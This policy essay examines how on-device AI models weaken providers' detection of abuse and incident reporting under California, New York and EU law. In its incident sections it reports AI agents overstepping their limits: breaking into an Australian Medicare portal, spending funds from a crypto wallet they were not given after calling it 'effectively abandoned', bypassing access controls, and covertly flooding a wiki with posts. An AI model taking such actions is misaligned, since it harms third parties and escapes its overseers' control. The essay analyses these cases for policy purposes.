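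Many prompts also look harmless on their own. Plenty of office workers, for example, ask a chatbot to tidy up a progress report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) discusses a grey zone of innocuous-looking requests. A provider can recognise such a request as part of a campaign only by reading it alongside others from the same accounts, which takes people and time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. OpenAI also did not end the Iranian campaign quickly, even though it had the logs. The earliest article it found dates from July 2025, and the latest from October 2026, the month of the report.

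The ban itself probably did little harm to the Russian operators. They lost a tool for translating, editing and writing reports, but kept the research centre, its unwitting staff and their contacts in the press. They could also try to return with new accounts. OpenAI (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban and used other companies' tools to make videos.

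OpenAI gained more from reading the prompts than from closing the accounts. The Russian operators had ChatGPT write their reports, which gave the company their own description of what they had done, including campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Linvill told NPR that they had used AI as a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who also had ChatGPT edit internal work reports. A local model would have written or edited the same reports without OpenAI seeing them.

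### How much computing power a campaign needs

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, argues that governments have concentrated on large models and neglected the harm that small ones can do. He suggests that when OpenAI closes attackers' accounts, offline models become more attractive to them. He set out to measure whether such models are good enough and whether ordinary hardware can run them at the necessary scale.

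For the first part, he downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. He averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks, which include tests of mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. For each date and target score, he took all the models that had beaten the target by then and found the 25th-percentile size, meaning that a quarter of them were that size or smaller. This keeps a single unusual model from determining the result. The size needed for an average score of 35% fell roughly tenfold in a year, or by half about every three and a half months.

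These figures are old. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, and many of the paper's web references date from May 2025, so the year in question probably ended well before publication. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and that a high score does not make a model useful. Still, small models such as Muse Glimmer have improved so much since then that the general trend is hard to doubt.

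For the second part, Puri estimated the computing power needed for four kinds of campaign, each based on real events. One was a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages on the Brexit referendum in two weeks. Another was a 2015 fraud in which attackers impersonated employees of Ubiquiti, a network equipment maker, and took more than $46 million. The other two were phone fraud with cloned voices and the mass production of fake nude images.

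He ran small text, speech and image models on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and measured the arithmetic and memory traffic that each output required. He multiplied these by the number of outputs and divided by the length of the campaign to get the speed a chip must sustain. Because nobody knows the exact numbers, he repeated the calculation with many random combinations of values. For the Twitter campaign, the values ranged over 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens, written over 15 to 30 days by a model with 2 to 30 billion weights. He then widened the range tenfold in each direction to allow for steps he had left out and for more efficient software.

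One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle much of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s would exceed even the highest estimates, and Puri found that they could be bought on eBay for thousands of dollars.

The Twitter campaign needs at most 100,000 posts of 100 tokens in 15 days, which is 10 million tokens, or about 8 per second. Meta measured nearly 24 tokens per second for Glimmer, a model at the top of Puri's size range, on an Apple laptop. Voice fraud is more demanding, because the computer has to transcribe what the victim says, compose a reply of up to 30 tokens and speak it, all within one or two seconds. Glimmer could miss that deadline on the same laptop without speculative decoding, but a smaller model would probably meet it.

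Puri also concludes that if governments lowered the computing thresholds in their rules far enough to catch these campaigns, they would disrupt ordinary business and research, because every legitimate workload he examined needed more computing power than any of the campaigns. That comparison seems overstated. By the usual estimate of two operations per weight for each token, the Twitter campaign needs between 10,000 and 600,000 trillion operations, while he estimates that a day's transcription at a 20-seat call centre needs only 10 to 100 trillion. His conclusion still holds, because he estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 100,000 to 1 million trillion operations, and a limit low enough to catch the campaigns would probably restrict that kind of research too.

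A more serious limitation is that Puri calculates the cost of producing the material but assumes that it would work. He concedes that nobody has fully proved that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out these campaigns, though he cites some supporting experiments. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people identified fake faces only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing.

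But persuasive text is only part of a campaign. Puri's Ubiquiti simulation starts with an attacker who already has access to the company's email accounts, and his Twitter simulation leaves out the work of creating and maintaining 13,000 accounts. The Russian and Iranian operators also had to find outlets that would carry their stories, and the Russians had to recruit staff. In 2024 KQED quoted Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, arguing that AI helps with volume and translation but does not overcome the main challenge of distribution. A banned user who switches to a local model has the same distribution problem as before the ban.

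### Who has moved and who has stayed

The best evidence that operators move away from hosted services comes from CopyCop, a Russian network. According to Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, it has set up more than 300 websites since early 2025 that pose as local news outlets, political parties and fact-checking organisations. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* presents evidence that the network writes its articles with open-weight models it hosts itself, instead of Western AI services. A model on the network's own server is not strictly on-device, but its developer can see just as little of how it is used.

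CopyCop's reasons for using its own models are less clear. After researchers and journalists exposed the network, Recorded Future (2024) had noticed fewer traces of AI in its output and changes to its hosting in the United States, so its operators evidently pay attention to exposure. They may have chosen their own models to escape monitoring, but they may also have wanted to save money or avoid refusals.

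Other Russian operators have kept paying for hosted models. All Eyes on Wagner (2026), an investigative project, obtained two recent invoices for ChatGPT and Claude linked to Artur Tevosyan, a leading figure in Politology's work in the Central African Republic. Politology is an influence network now controlled by the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, which could presumably afford a graphics card to run a model locally. Lautman notes that the investigators did not establish a connection between these accounts and Dark Clark, although Dark Clark's operators had claimed credit for some of Politology's work and repeatedly asked ChatGPT about it.

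Dark Clark is evidence that users don't easily move to local models. Its operators used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, mostly for writing and translation that a model on a good laptop could probably have handled. Linvill's remark about shortcuts suggests that people who use a chatbot to avoid writing reports are unlikely to want to maintain a model. The Iranians had a better reason to stay with ChatGPT, since they needed English good enough to get past an editor. Criminals also seem to value convenience. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI-as-a-service* that they are sharing tools, prompts and access more than they are developing their own AI.

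OpenAI noted in 2025 that it was increasingly finding people who used several models at once. One example was the returning Russian operation, which had ChatGPT write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video generators. An operator could likewise use a hosted model for harmless-looking work and a local one for anything incriminating. The provider would then see only part of the campaign and might not recognise it.

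None of this shows how common displacement is. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but it looks for users of its own models, so an operator who has only ever used a local one would not normally appear in that count. Outside researchers can find such an operator only if the published material or the websites contain clues. Banned users clearly can move to local models for much of this work, but there is little evidence that many do, and this will probably remain true because those who move successfully are the hardest to find.

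### What platforms, banks and police can still detect

Propaganda has to reach an audience, and the companies that carry it can act without knowing which model wrote it. In 2024 Meta banned Stoic, an Israeli firm behind one influence operation, from its platforms and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Researchers can also investigate campaigns through websites and servers. Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) examines the digital infrastructure of another Israeli company and identifies a campaign that included training government employees in Angola. Recorded Future recommends countering CopyCop by monitoring web domains, verifying content and sharing intelligence, none of which requires a model provider's help.

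Much of the evidence against the International Burke Institute was also public. Anyone could have discovered that its articles were copied, or noticed that an article about Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the nickname of a former German governing coalition, and the phrase was probably a machine translation. But the website was obscure, so somebody first needed a reason to examine it, and that reason came from ChatGPT's logs.

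Fraud has to end in a payment, and a bank can question a large payment to an unfamiliar account regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the request. Ubiquiti's employees sent the money by wire transfer, and a cloned voice on the telephone leads to the same kind of transfer. Police can also trace the payments, including the salaries that Dark Clark paid its researchers. If they seize a computer, they may find a local model and any logs its owner kept.

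All these checks come late, because a platform sees a post after somebody has written it, and a bank sees a fraud when the victim is already trying to pay. Neither sees the drafts or the reports to superiors that explained the Russian campaign. The checks also work only if the harm passes through a platform or a bank. If someone uses a hosted model to plan an attack and tells nobody, the provider's logs may contain the only warning.

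## California's reporting laws: incidents that the provider cannot see

OpenAI chose to publish what it learned from the Russian and Iranian accounts, but California now requires some companies to report what they learn, under two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in the autumn of 2025. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to developers of the largest AI models, and Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) applies to companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. Neither law exempts models that run on the user's own device. An app maker can still do most of what SB 243 requires when its model runs on a phone. On-device use weakens SB 53 more, because a developer has to report only the incidents it discovers, and it may discover none that involve a downloaded copy.

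### One companion app, hosted and on the phone

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines an operator as anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to users in California. A companion chatbot gives human-like replies and can meet a person's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots, simple voice-activated speakers and video game characters that can discuss only the game. The definition does not mention servers, and a later section refers to access through an application, a browser or any other format.

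An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. From 1 July 2027, each operator must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, stating how many referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and describing its protocols. The report may not contain personal information about users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

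A second law, Adam's Law, adds duties towards children. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. The law replaces SB 243's provisions on minors with a much longer list, most of which takes effect in July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

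Suppose a small company sells a companion app that sends each message to a model on another firm's servers. The company is the operator even though it didn't make the model. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also reads the definition of "operator" as including businesses that deploy another company's chatbot. It advises operators to keep logs detailed enough to count referrals, which may mean amending their contracts with suppliers. If the app company then releases a version with a small model that runs on the phone, it is still the operator because it still makes the chatbot available to Californians.

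| Duty | Can the company comply when the model runs on the phone? | What the phone has to send back |
|---|---|---|
| Refer suicidal users to a crisis service | Yes, the app can check messages and show a hotline number, even offline | Nothing |
| Report the yearly number of referrals | Yes, if the app keeps a tally | One number, with no name attached |
| Limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the setting | Yes on one device, but a child may have several | Nothing, or the minutes used each day |
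| Respond to a credible and imminent threat that a child will self-harm | Yes | An alert to a parent, or nothing if the app connects the child to a helpline |
| Keep records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it for three years, in certain cases | Not reliably, because the child may lose the phone or delete the app | The conversation |
| Accept reports from third parties about risks to children | Yes, through a website | Nothing |

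The yearly tally is the easiest of these to move to a phone, because the law requires only a total. The company would still miss phones that are offline or no longer have the app. If 80,000 of 100,000 phones sent in tallies totaling 1,200 referrals, the company could estimate 1,500 for all the phones by assuming that the rest were similar. But SB 243 requires the number of referrals issued and makes no provision for estimates.

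The tally of referrals is also a weak measure of harm. A chatbot that fails to recognise a crisis issues no referral, so a company with poor detection reports a low number. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 243 as requiring protocols to detect suicidal thoughts as well as respond to them. A hosted provider that improves its detection can run the new version over old conversations to find the crises it missed, but the phone app's maker can't do that if it has kept only the tallies.

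Keeping conversations is the hardest duty to reconcile with a model that runs on the phone, since sending them to the company removes much of the privacy that local use offers. The wording of Adam's Law may let companies avoid this duty. When there is an imminent threat, the operator may connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting the parents, although Lecher describes the alert as compulsory. The operator must preserve the conversation if it has given notice under that provision, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. On a natural reading, connecting a child to a crisis line is not giving notice, so an operator that always chose the crisis line and never received conversations from the phone would rarely have to keep any.

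It is unclear who must comply with SB 243 when users put the companion together themselves. Someone can download an open-weight model, load it into a general chat program and write instructions that give it a personality. The model's developer has published weights without the "natural language interface" that the law's definition requires. The chat program's author supplies an interface but may not know that anyone uses it for companionship. A court could perhaps treat that author as the operator of a platform. Otherwise, nobody has to provide crisis referrals, and the crises go uncounted.

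### SB 53 and the threshold for a frontier model

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. One with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers can carry out both duties wherever people later run the model.

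Few models that fit on a home computer are likely to reach the threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight for each token of training text. By that estimate, a model with 30 billion weights, the size of Muse Glimmer, would have to train on about 560 trillion tokens. A phone model with 3 billion weights would need ten times as many. Developers of open-weight models have typically reported training on tens of trillions. Reinforcement learning adds computation, but it would have to add a great deal for these models to reach the threshold. If a company's larger models make it a frontier developer, SB 53 still requires it to report only incidents that involve its frontier models. The law encourages reports about other models but does not require them.

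Distillation complicates this, because a small model can acquire some of the abilities of a teacher model above the threshold. SB 53 counts later modifications that a developer makes to an existing model, which fits fine-tuning better than training a separate student model with its own weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation. The amended act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definition and leaves out distillation, which removes the rule most likely to cover capable models on home computers.

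### Which incidents developers must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and two of them make little sense for a model that anyone may download. One is unauthorised access to, modification of, or removal of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. A developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence has authorised people to obtain and modify them. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has no such controls or monitoring when the model runs on someone else's laptop.

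The other two kinds of incident also apply to downloaded models. In one, loss of control of a model causes death or injury. The other is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition also requires that the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. The public would hear about a disaster on that scale, but the developer might not learn that its model was involved.

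Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A company that never discovers the incident breaks neither deadline. The law comes closest to requiring developers to look for incidents in its rule that those with revenue above $500 million must publish frameworks describing how they identify such incidents. A developer of downloadable models could presumably comply by stating that it relies on news reports and emails sent to it.

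New York's deadline is stricter. Under the RAISE Act, which uses the same four kinds of incident, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion, although the 72 hours don't start until it has some facts. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models "operating in whole or in part" in New York, which would include a copy on a laptop in Buffalo. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations.

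Governor Kathy Hochul anticipated the problem of missing information. When she signed the original act in December 2025, she issued a memo on the changes she had agreed with legislators. Under the memo, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of its own knowledge. The reporting section of the amended act does not include this language, which would have spared developers from guessing but given the state no more information.

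Congress may replace these rules. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would count as an incident any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that it would override the incident-reporting rules in both states. The wider definition would produce more reports, but few of the additional ones would come from companies without logs.

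### The Medicare breach, from detection to correction

Incident reporting has four stages: detecting that something went wrong, attributing it to a particular model, reporting it to a person who can act, and correcting the cause. OpenAI's 2026 disclosures show how slow this can be even when a company runs the model itself and has all the records.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

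OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Attributing the breach was easy because the evidence was in OpenAI's records of its own model.

OpenAI took another 29 days to report the breach. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security authorities learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

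Both Services Australia and OpenAI had to make fixes. Services Australia began fixing the weakness in its portal while it was still investigating. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since blocked its models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such runs.

The breach almost certainly fell outside the definitions of a reportable incident in both California's SB 53 and New York's law. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had obtained patient records, nobody was hurt, and the controls that the agent got around belonged to the Australian government. If the breach had qualified and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, SB 53 would have required a report by 27 August, and New York's rule, had it been in force, would have required one by 15 August. Both states wrote their laws for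 much worse events. Regulators could learn most from serious but ordinary incidents, but they hear about these only if a company volunteers the information.

The breach was one of 19 incidents listed on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most were from May or June, and Forlini reports that OpenAI generally discovered or disclosed them months later. The company did not know about three of the latest four until August or September. In one of these, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money in it to finish a task. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another case, an automated grader, a second AI model that scored an agent's work, did not consistently mark the agent down for bypassing a government website's access controls.

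These are close to the best conditions a provider can have. The first six reports on the page, which OpenAI published on 16 September, concerned models in training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI therefore did not have to deal with customers' privacy or another company's systems, yet it still missed incidents for weeks. A hosted provider's records do not guarantee that it will notice an incident promptly, but they allow it to go back and look, which it could not do for an agent on a hobbyist's computer.

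### What happens to the number of reports

An example with invented numbers shows how a move to devices could affect official figures. Suppose AI models contribute to 1,000 serious events a year, and the authorities receive reports of 40% of those on hosted services and 2% of those on devices.

| Share of events on hosted services | Reports from hosted services | Reports from devices | Total reports | Actual events |
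|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 360 | 2 | 362 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 200 | 10 | 210 | 1,000 |

Reports fall by 42%, although harm does not change. In general, if a share h of N events is hosted, the number of reports is N × (0.40h + 0.02(1 − h)). Each percentage point of events that moves from hosted services to devices reduces reports by 3.8 per 1,000 events. With half of all events on devices, the authorities would receive 362 reports again only if harm rose by 72%, to about 1,724 events.

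An official who looked only at the totals might conclude that AI had become safer. The official might also look for harm in the wrong place, because devices would account for half of the harm but less than 5% of the reports. This matters particularly for SB 53, because its purpose, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, is to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Evidence mainly from hosted services would tend to produce more rules for those services, which could give companies and users another reason to leave them.

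The invented reporting rates can be split into two stages, noticing an event and tracing it to a model. Suppose a hosted provider notices half of all events and can trace 80% of those to its model, which gives the 40% rate. On devices, suppose somebody notices 20% of events but can trace only 10% of those to a model, which gives the 2% rate. If investigators could trace half of the noticed events on devices, the reporting rate would rise to 10%, and the second row of the table would show 50 reports from devices instead of 10. Better forensic work by police and security companies could raise the tracing rate that much without anyone monitoring private computers.

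Nobody knows the true rates. The example also assumes that the events that move to devices are as easy to detect as those that stay. If careful criminals move first, hosted providers would have caught fewer of them anyway, and reports would fall by less. Reports would still fall as long as the authorities hear about a larger share of hosted events than of local ones, which is very likely. Officials could adjust for the change if they knew how much AI use had moved to devices, but download counts don't measure use. Makers of apps with local models could provide some of this information by publishing their numbers of active users.

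### Reports from users, victims and researchers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require the state to give members of the public, as well as companies, a way to report critical safety incidents. From July 2027, Adam's Law requires chatbot operators that admit children to accept reports from third parties, and the state's attorney general must open a channel for complaints by 1 January 2028. People can use all these channels as easily for a model on a laptop as for a hosted one, but the person who knows about the model may have no reason to report an incident.

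Users are good witnesses to harm they suffer themselves. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, records that a model deleted users' files and entire business databases. The users knew what they had lost and which model they had been using. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an earlier case in which an agent with access to a user's computer changed the system until it no longer worked, and the user described it on social media. A local model could do the same damage, and its user could report it too. But the OECD entry relies on news coverage, so a monitor of this kind will miss events that no journalist writes about.

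Researchers can find incidents that leave public traces. In September 2026, a team led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode for weeks. The company acknowledged the omission the day after the researchers published, and promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour.

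OpenAI evidently responded to outside pressure. It had documented the Medicare breach well before the researchers' report appeared, but it did not email Services Australia until five days after that acknowledgement. If the agents had been running on private computers, researchers could still have found the posts, but no company could have confirmed where they came from or stopped them.

Victims who never used the model are in a weaker position. The published timeline of the Medicare breach shows no investigation by Services Australia before OpenAI's email, which came nearly three months after the breach. Even an organisation that notices an intrusion usually can't tell whether an AI agent was responsible. A user who is the wrongdoer has a strong reason not to report it. When the user is a child in crisis, a report may depend on a parent finding the conversation on the phone.

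App makers could make it easier for willing users to report incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep certain information for investigators, and notes that an agent's written reasoning can help identify what caused an incident. An app with a local model could store that reasoning on the device for a few weeks and offer a button that lets the user send it to the company, along with the model version. This would help with detection and attribution, and the company would receive nothing from users who did not press the button.

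Reports from the public also help only if officials read them. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish yearly figures on critical safety incidents, but only for incidents it has reviewed. Reports about downloaded models will come mostly from the public, so the office could legally leave them out of its figures. A small amendment could require it to review any credible report about a model that no provider hosts.

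## The EU AI Act applied to a downloaded model

The EU AI Act attaches most of a developer's duties to a model's first appearance on the EU market, whether people then run the model on a server or at home. Moving models to devices therefore weakens the Act less than the American laws. California's SB 53, for example, requires a developer to report only the incidents it happens to discover after release. But for a small open-weight model, the duties that remain under the EU Act are mostly about copyright, and the safety duties apply only above a scale of training that few home models reach.

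Suppose an American company trains a language model with 30 billion weights, about as many as Muse Glimmer, on 15 trillion tokens and releases it under the Apache 2.0 licence. A student in Turin downloads the weights and chats with the model on a laptop. Under the Act, the company is a provider because it developed the model and placed it on the market under its own name. A deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The Act also distinguishes an AI system, which is a working product such as a chatbot, from a model, which is a component of the system.

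### Three routes to the laptop

Placing a product on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Free supply counts if it is part of a commercial activity. For example, under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company places a model on the market when it first offers the weights for download in the EU, uploads them to a public repository, or ships them inside a mobile app through an app store. The company that uploads a model is still the provider if someone else runs the repository. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

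If an app maker in Lyon builds the model into a note-taking app, the American company remains the provider of the model and the app maker is the provider of the system, so both have duties. But if the American company supplied the model only outside the EU and clearly excluded its use in the EU, the app maker becomes the provider of both the model and the system.

A developer could try to exploit that exclusion by writing "not for use in the EU" into its licence while leaving the weights where any European can download them. It is unclear whether this would work. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that other guidance on the Act suggests restrictions in usage terms may be insufficient. A developer that blocked downloads from European addresses would have a better case.

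### What the company owes for a small open model

The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Models with only about a billion weights can reach that figure, so many phone models count. Article 53 of the Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

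- to keep technical documentation for the authorities
- to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- to publish a summary of the content used for training

Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. A provider can do all this from its own offices, wherever people run the model.

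Open-source developers are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The Apache licence meets these conditions, but a licence that limits use to research or requires large companies to negotiate separate terms does not. The Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions, so a developer can forbid seriously dangerous uses without losing the exemption.

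The Commission also treats a requirement to hand over personal data as a form of payment, unless the data are used only for the security of the model. A developer that made users send back their conversations for product research would therefore lose the exemption. One that collected data only for security could keep it, so the Act allows some monitoring of open models, but the exemption does not require any.

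In the example, the company must have a copyright policy and a summary of the content used to train its model. If the model stays below the Act's threshold for systemic risk, these rules do not require the company to test it for dangerous abilities or report what people do with it.

### Whether the model poses systemic risk

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in it if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. For a standard language model, the Commission accepts the same estimate as in the SB 53 example:

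training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per weight to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. For the example model, training takes 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 27% of the 10^25 threshold. The company would need to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Some small models in the Commission's worked examples were trained on 36 trillion tokens, which would bring a model of this size to 65%. The Commission allows estimates an error of 30%, which is too small to bring either total up to the threshold.

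Synthetic data, which is text written by another model, can change this. If the text is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the computation used to generate it, including any spent on text it then discarded. If 2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens came from a larger model that uses 400 billion weights per token, generating them took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per weight. If the company generated ten times as much text and kept only the best tenth, generating it all took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the small model above the 10^25 threshold.

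Distillation raises a similar problem. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the teacher, so Slaughter and May warn that a student model can take on many of its teacher's capabilities and remain below the threshold. But in the classic form of distillation, where the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, the teacher also has to process every token in the training text. The Commission has no example of this, but its general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, which should include the computation used to run the teacher.

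| How the company trained its 30-billion-parameter model | Total FLOP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens of existing text | 2.7 × 10^24 | 27% |
| The same number of tokens, 2 trillion of them private synthetic text | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% |
| As above, but keeping only a tenth of the synthetic text generated | 1.9 × 10^25 | 187% |
| Classic distillation, with the 400-billion-weight teacher processing all 15 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^25 | 147% |

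So two models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An outsider who has the weights can count the parameters but can't tell how much text the company threw away.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a smaller version of a model inherits the original's legal status. The Commission treats whatever a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life, and mentions distillation and quantisation as techniques that make it hard to tell one model from the next. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) concludes from this that distilled and quantised versions include the original's training computation in their totals. That must be right for a quantised copy, which is still the same model. For a distilled student with its own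 weights, it conflicts with the annex to the guidelines, where the Commission expressly excludes the computation used to train the teacher. The annex looks like the better guide because it deals with the calculation directly. However, if the student starts from some of the teacher's weights, the Commission does count the computation that trained them.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It expects this standard to change as the field advances. Models that fit on a home graphics card trail the leading ones by months, so a small model can do much of what brought last year's leading models under the stricter rules and still fall short of this year's standard. A model could also be designated for its impact, but Annex XIII of the Act measures reach partly by the number of registered users,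 and people who download weights need not register with the developer.

### The student in Turin

Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The Commission considers them one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that a modification qualifies if it used more than a third of the original training computation. For the example model, that threshold is 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

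Suppose the student fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of history books. By the same formula, this takes 6 × (30 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, and the threshold is 500,000 times higher. At 100 trillion operations per second, which is generous for a laptop, the fine-tuning would take five hours and reaching the threshold would take about 285 years. If the student could neither know nor estimate the compute used to train the original model, the threshold would fall to a third of 10^23 FLOP, which would still take more than ten years to reach.

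The computation-based rule of thumb spares hobbyists and small companies paperwork, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach its threshold. But computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Someone who publishes a more dangerous version of a model will usually have used far too little computation to count as a provider under this rule. If the Commission could find that person, it could still rely on the broader test of significant change.

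The Commission justifies the rule partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of small ones, so the provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk should assess, before release, what other people could do to it with modest fine-tuning.

The student is not a deployer either. Article 3(4) excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of a deployer, and Article 2(10) exempts natural persons from deployer obligations when they use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional activity. The student would not normally be a provider, even though that definition covers putting a system into service for one's own use, because a provider must do so under its own name or trademark and a chatbot on a private laptop normally has neither.

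The exemption depends on the purpose of use, so it would also cover the student on a hosted service, though the provider's usage policy would still apply. If the student starts using the laptop for paid translation work, the exemption ends and the student becomes a deployer. Deployers have few duties for ordinary office tasks but more for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants.

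### After release: Article 55 and serious incidents

If the company did throw away nine-tenths of its synthetic text, the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has met or will meet that threshold. It may argue that the model is an exception and not among the most advanced, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the category. The open-source exemptions no longer apply, and Article 55 adds four duties.

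| Duty under Article 55 | Before the company publishes the weights | Once copies are on laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by simulating attacks | The company can test every version it has | It can keep testing its own copy, but not versions that users have changed |
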